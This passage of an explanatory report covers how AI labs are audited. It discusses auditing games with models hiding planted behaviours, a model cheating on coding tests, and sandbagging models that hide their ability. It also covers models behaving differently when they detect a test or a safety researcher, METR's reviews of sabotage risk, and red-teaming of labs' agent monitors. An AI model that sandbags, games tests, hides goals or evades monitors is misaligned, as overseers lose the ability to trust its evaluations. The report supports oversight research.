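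Four teams are also too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. A team that included some of the same researchers therefore gave the game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-search and white-box tools found the aim in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the internals were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

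In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with a publicly available model. Two black-box techniques that had made the original model reveal something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new one. Sheshadri and colleagues also found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws, which suggests a common mechanism. They didn't run the game with human teams, and said they were unsure whether finding this feature would have led auditors to the secret.

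### Do white-box tools find more?

A larger experiment had a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily admit to. One behaviour was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

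With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit. In the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

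The agent's use of the tools explains part of this. White-box tools produce long, noisy output, and the agent sometimes followed false leads or failed to see what the evidence meant. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the test cases. A white-box tool found evidence related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A skilled person, or a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used here, might have done better.

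*AuditBench* suggests that white-box access helps little without good tools and people who can use them. Its success rates may also overstate how well real audits would do. Every model had a planted fault, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none. In the group that was hardest to audit, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average, even with ten guesses. A lab's statement that auditors "had white-box access and found nothing" would therefore mean little unless the auditors had also shown that they could find planted faults in similar models.

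### Rare failures

Testers are often looking for something that a model does rarely. Suppose a tester picks 10,000 questions at random from the kind that users ask, and the model answers all of them safely. The arithmetic for sampling a lab's releases also gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that this tester can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. Even a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day if people used a popular model 100 million times a day.

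| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a model that fails fairly often would probably also pass every test. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, users would meet 1,000 failures a day, yet 10,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of catching one. To rule out more than one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of real use.

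How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Thirty thousand bad jokes a day would be tolerable, but thirty thousand answers that encourage suicide would not, and even one answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could be too many.

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the model fails only in very long conversations, which make up 1% of its use, and the tester's 10,000 questions are all short. Then the clean result is no evidence of how often the model fails across a million conversations a day. Similarly, if the tester made the 10,000 questions by rewording 100 originals, the result may provide little more evidence than 100 tests would.

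The wording of a test question can affect results more than the choice of model does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. A tester who used only a few standard phrasings could have ranked the models wrongly.

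Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep trying different prompts until one works. The failure rate among ordinary users is weak evidence of how hard that is. To measure that difficulty, a tester has to attack the model deliberately and report how much skill and time the attack took.

### Showing that a model can't do something

If a model does something dangerous once in a fair test, the tester has shown that it can. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, because the tester may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or run out of time. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that users have discovered many abilities only after a model's release, by finding better prompts or connecting the model to other software. A model that looked harmless at release could therefore turn out to be dangerous years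 later.

A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors would notice. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability. A second team had to judge whether each model was sandbagging.

After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

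Training was much better at bringing out the hidden ability than at detecting that a model had hidden it. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Testers need that proof to determine whether a model is deceptive, but they may not need it if they only want to know how dangerous the model could be, in which case they can report the higher score.

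The first team trained its models directly to underperform and tried hard to make them difficult to identify. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to detect, because its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, but its full ability might also be harder to restore. AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that training to restore ability may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to show the model a perfect answer. Outside testers also often lack the access needed to train a model.

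An honest auditor could therefore report that experts with certain tools and a certain number of hours didn't get useful help from the model in making a weapon, and that fine-tuning didn't change this. The auditor would not claim that the model can't provide such help.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Volkswagen once designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues used this case in 2023 to warn that labs could game standardised tests of AI. A model may also detect signs of a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the lab intends it. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

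The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, which found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it works out that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Testers may therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger, but underestimating it is the greater worry for anyone relying on a clean report.

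Anthropic tested the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internals to make it less likely to say it was in a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test. This check requires white-box access, and it is a better argument for such access than the results of *AuditBench*.

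A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. A tester can count these remarks, but the count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator saw so many of these remarks that it declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator deserves credit for this, because an inspector who always gives a verdict will sometimes give one that the evidence doesn't support.

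Evaluation awareness also weakens one of the main arguments for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued in 2024 that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That is true only if the model responds to an auditor's questions as it would to anyone else's.

### When the model knows who is asking

In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published evidence that models respond differently to different users. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while changing only the apparent user. Many AI tools already give models information about the user. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can include the user's email address in the model's input.

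The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

The differences were small on average. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also used its written reasoning more often. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction with invented employees, so the employer's name alone seems to matter. The effect was much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence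 fell by 5 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues then presented the user as Askell to 24 models from six families. Twenty-two expressed less confidence in their own behaviour than they did with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30% of cases. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3% of cases, but their answers still shifted. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

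These shifts are too small to overturn most test results, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. But the names with the largest effects mostly belonged to AI safety researchers, who are among the people most likely to test a model. An auditor who uses an account in the name of a known safety organisation may be measuring how the model treats auditors. Repeating part of the test from ordinary accounts would show whether the account makes a difference. Testing only with invented names may not be enough, because a model could behave differently towards a real person, such as a head of state.

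### Is the tested model the one in service?

A tester's findings apply to the version tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a lab may change a model so much in the 20 working days before release that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. If the lab instead gives testers a later version but less time, they have less chance to find anything.

After the release, the tester can put the same questions to the public model and compare the answers. Models don't always answer a question the same way, so this takes many questions. Suppose the tested version refused 98% of dangerous requests and the public one refuses 96%. With 100 requests each, the tester would expect two failures against four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 each, the tester would expect about 20 against 40, which probably isn't chance. The tester could still miss a change that affected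 only one rare subject.

A cryptographic hash allows a more exact check. It is a short code computed from the file of a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The lab could give the tester the hash of the tested model, and an inspector could later recalculate it from the file on the lab's servers. A match would show that the two files are the same, but not that the lab uses that file to answer customers' questions.

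Two methods could in principle close this gap. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab would prove mathematically that a given answer came from the model with the published hash, without revealing the weights. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of the hardware, would certify which program it was running. Charnock and colleagues discuss both mainly as ways to let testers examine a model without exposing the lab's secrets. They say the methods probably have to become more efficient on very large computations and easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

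Even a perfect proof about the weights would not cover the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model. For now, to know whether the tested system is the one in service, readers have to rely largely on the lab's records of what it changed and when, which a process audit would examine.

### Should auditors sample real use?

Auditors could avoid some of these problems by reading conversations between real users and the deployed system. The model is also less likely to behave as if it were being tested in these conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that "testing environments cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors have to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking."

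Steinhardt is not convinced that people should spend their time reviewing randomly chosen conversations. He objects that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

Steinhardt has the better argument about the worst dangers. If nobody has yet asked a model for help with a new pathogen, no sample of its conversations will show how it would respond. Random samples are also likely to miss rare events. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 conversations would need more than 300 hours, and could still miss a failure that happened thousands of times a day. Software could pick out suspicious conversations, but it would mainly find the kinds of trouble its designers had thought of.

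Chiodo's approach suits harms that are already fairly common, such as flattering users or giving poor advice to people in distress. Testers can pose as a distressed user, but they may not write as distressed people do or keep talking for three weeks. Auditors could learn how often the harm happens by reading real conversations, though they would need strict rules to protect the privacy of people who never expected a stranger to read what they wrote.

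Sampling also can't start until people are using the model. Before release, a tester could take recent questions that users asked the previous model, remove the personal details, and put the same questions to the new model. This would make the test more realistic, but it works better for single questions than for long tasks, where each step depends on how people and websites responded to the previous step.

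## What have the first inspections inside AI labs found?

Much of the public record of outsiders working inside AI labs comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR once corrected people who took it for an auditor, explaining that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. By October 2026, six of its staff had workspace in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named it as an example of the evaluators who should check that labs keep their safety commitments.

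### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has argued in several published reports that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed those reports. The reviews resemble attestation engagements, since METR is judging the company's statement about itself. But no professional standard specifies how much evidence METR needs.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning a future model's training data. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of the company's main reasons was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

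Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, another Anthropic team's draft review of it, and sample data from its tests. The reviewers also interviewed key employees. They asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers. They had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, and conceded that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

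METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might follow a bad goal without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning, though METR thought this was unlikely. It also approved of Anthropic's redactions, which were small and clearly marked.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The review improved the report, but readers know how many faults the company had originally left in only because METR gave the earlier count in a footnote.

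In March 2026 METR avoided this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the original text and a later revision, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted Anthropic's alignment tests. Those tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

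METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available before a release. This evidence was also weaker than it looked, because labs can take months to notice what their models have done, as Anthropic did with the break-ins it discovered later in 2026.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," the reviewers wrote. Much of their criticism concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a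 no, and a single error matters in a small survey. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's overall verdict was the same in October and May, so a reader who saw only the verdict would not have known that METR found the company's evidence adequate in October but inadequate in May.

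METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to another gap, since reviewing a report's redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report. Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the company had not published, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. Readers therefore can't assume that a report without redactions includes all the evidence.

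### The terms of the four-company pilot

METR also ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, under terms described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering the industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve the report.

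Companies could leave the pilot unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their information. This probably made recruiting them easier. But a company with something embarrassing to hide has the most reason to leave, so a report written on these terms may describe only companies that were content with what METR found. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any of them would have stayed after a worse result.

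The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR was unusually frank about why it had accepted all this. It needs good working relationships with the companies, and said this affected the pilot's design and its own later decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful auditor would leave out a claim they couldn't defend, and METR stands by its conclusions. But it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer choosing between two labs would want.

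Later engagements did not always give METR more independence. In September 2026, METR summarised its assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the summary. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to test the model.

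### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed inspection so far, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build its successors, new models may arrive faster, leaving outsiders less time to check each one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, a little over half the time AstraZeneca's ethics audit took. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models.

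The data also covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that one useful item was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR include in its timeline a model that never reached the public. But METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

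Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. Deciding which research question to pursue is much less well specified, and METR was unsure how far the result applied to such work.

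| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How fast have scores on Anthropic's benchmark index grown since October 2025? | About 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if METR analyses the benchmarks differently? | Anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
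| What if it includes models from all developers? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The index, Anthropic's version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The confidence interval is fairly narrow, but Brinsa notes that it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty also changes the estimate a lot, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

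Bot Mutiny gives at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Or other developers may do more than Anthropic to tune their models for benchmarks. METR did not rely on the index alone, but much of its other evidence is secret.

The staff's impressions would have given a very different answer. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run, and the result may be useless. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was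 probably the largest cause of the speed-up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not find that AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs of this.

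### What METR saw and readers did not

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the report's notice. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence. It included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The hidden material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

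Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might help other labs speed up. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

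McCandlish's argument is plausible. A detailed account of how a lab doubled its speed would be very useful to a rival, and publishing it could make everyone's AI more dangerous. But this is a problem for any inspection of how fast a lab is moving, because the best evidence will usually be a trade secret. In October 2025 Anthropic could redact a few technical details and leave most of METR's case intact, but a year later most of the case consisted of technical details.

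Readers can still test Anthropic's released models on public benchmarks and compare the results with the release dates. They can also read METR's list of hidden evidence and see which conclusions depend on it. But they have to trust METR about the unreleased models, the intermediate measures and what employees said in interviews. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate records, because METR did not test the unreleased models itself. If someone at Anthropic had supplied false scores, METR might not have discovered it in eleven weeks of careful analysis.

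Anthropic had reasons to care how the result looked. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. News that a company is speeding up might please investors but worry regulators. There is no evidence that Anthropic distorted the data in either direction, but a financial auditor would want to test figures that mattered this much to a share sale.

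METR also disclosed two problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it is unknown whether the result would have been embarrassing. The other problem was that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The spring pilot allowed silent exits, so readers might never have heard about a dropped check, but this disclosure at least lets them ask about it next time.

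### The difference between the public and private reports

METR used the same access to review another Anthropic risk report, from August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

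In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

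A speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's public statement could be true and still mislead readers, who might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider without the private version could not have made this criticism, so inspection can be useful even when the inspector can't publish the underlying evidence.

The November estimates don't show whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, because the twofold figure includes gains from other causes, such as hiring. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit. Without AI it would make 1.2 units, so AI multiplies its progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the overall speed-up were 3 instead, AI's multiple would be 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. METR said that neither overall figure would surprise it,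 but under the 80% assumption only the threefold speed-up would mean that AI had at least doubled the pace.

In all four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, METR criticised some of the reasoning or wording but agreed that the risk was low. One would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if METR was reluctant to reject a company's main conclusion. It will be easier to tell these explanations apart when a lab publishes a conclusion that later turns out to be wrong.

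### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for evaluators

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

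OpenAI followed a month later with agreements for four embedded assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). One of them is METR, which now works inside both companies.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of an employee | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
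| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of skills. Goodfire specialises in examining models' internals, for example, while Transluce has studied how models respond to different users. Having four assessors also makes it harder for the company to end all outside scrutiny by falling out with one. But an assessor who works within an agreed scope may find a problem that extends beyond it. An assessor with access close to an employee's has a better chance of investigating further, provided the company doesn't refuse the request.

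OpenAI's power to request a delay could matter more than it seems, because an accurate finding about a model can go out of date within weeks. After a two-month delay, a company may end up answering questions about a model it no longer uses. An assessor can presumably refuse the request, but it would know that it might need the company's cooperation on its next project.

Both companies can remove confidential information, and "narrow" redactions may differ little from "confidential" ones in practice. Amodei had said that Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Almost everything a reader would need to check METR's November estimate was proprietary, so a company can keep this promise and still hide most of the evidence.

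An inspection depends less on the company's willingness to publish when outsiders attack the lab's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. An inspector who gets past a monitor has shown that it has a fault, without needing to weigh surveys or benchmark scores.

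It is harder to establish that OpenAI has fixed the fault. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The exercise also covered OpenAI's monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July, three months before METR published the result.

### Can evaluators stay independent inside a lab?

Amodei's plan worried two people Krywko interviewed in September 2026. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, predicted that evaluators would get a badge and a desk, go out for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends.

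Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that handing them a million documents is as useless as handing them none. These two views are compatible, but acting on one makes it harder to act on the other. An auditor has to spend time with engineers to learn which documents matter, and the engineers will probably say more to someone they know. An auditor who interviewed engineers weekly would form fewer friendships than one who shared their office, but would also overhear less.

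Chiodo and Edwards also dislike the right to redact. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Amodei has promised not to remove unfavourable findings, which partly addresses the objection, but Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

Chiodo goes too far if he means that companies should never redact. An auditor who found a way to steal a model's weights should not publish the instructions. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because someone has to decide whether a passage would help a thief or only embarrass the company. At Anthropic, the company decides, and METR can tell readers if a redaction affected its conclusions. This is a real check, but METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

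In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a post in the newsletter Very Sane AI, Gyges (2026) flatly argues that it is not. Gyges's main complaint is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

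Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The record partly supports this criticism. METR's November assessment focused on only two questions in eleven weeks, and nobody completed the check on how Anthropic divides its computing power. Two and a half people could not reasonably examine a whole company in that time. But a small team can do useful work on a narrow question, as METR did when it compared the private and public versions of the August report.

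METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges believes are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a chain of grants to METR from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

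METR says on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It says it discloses the free tokens and any conflict of interest that it can't remove. These rules deal well with direct payments but less well with friendships or with donors who have invested in a lab, because disclosing these ties doesn't remove them.

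METR also depends less on any single donor than it once did. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That could pay for many of the tokens it now receives free, but only the labs can provide confidential records and access to unreleased models.

For this reason, Gyges's last objection may be the most serious. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that those supervisors act for a government and banks can't opt out of supervision. METR's account of the pilot supports this objection better than Gyges's findings about friendships or grants do. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and it would have had that need even if its staff had never met anyone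 who worked there.

Gyges also accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage regulation, which is much harder to support. METR has published the kind of criticism a company trying to avoid oversight would have wanted to keep quiet, including its finding in May that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion. A weak check can still uncover problems, but there is a danger that governments will treat it as a strong one.

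Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that the science doesn't support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, even an evaluator with legal powers and no ties to the lab would have to rely heavily on judgement. Readers would need to see the evidence behind that judgement, which makes the redactions in METR's November assessment a more serious problem.

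### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said its investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

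The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

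The public can't tell from these statements who is right. A lab may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives an outsider unauthorised access to secrets, even if the organisations work together, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish staff who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. To judge between these accounts, the public would need to know what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI's rules allowed them to tell METR.

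Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dispute may make its staff more guarded with outsiders. METR's assessors at OpenAI will be interviewing people who know that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that one of them attributes his dismissal to the way he communicated with METR. An evaluator that holds only fifteen interviews, as METR did at Anthropic, will learn much less if many of the answers are guarded.

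## Do paid inspectors report what they find? Evidence from field experiments and inspection records

METR takes no payment from the labs it inspects, but many private inspectors are paid by the companies they inspect. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire their own auditors. Inspectors who want to be hired again have a reason to overlook problems, but that doesn't prove they do. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers sent a second inspector to take the same measurements.

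### How plants in Gujarat chose their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant likely to pollute heavily must hire an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, then report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

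The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

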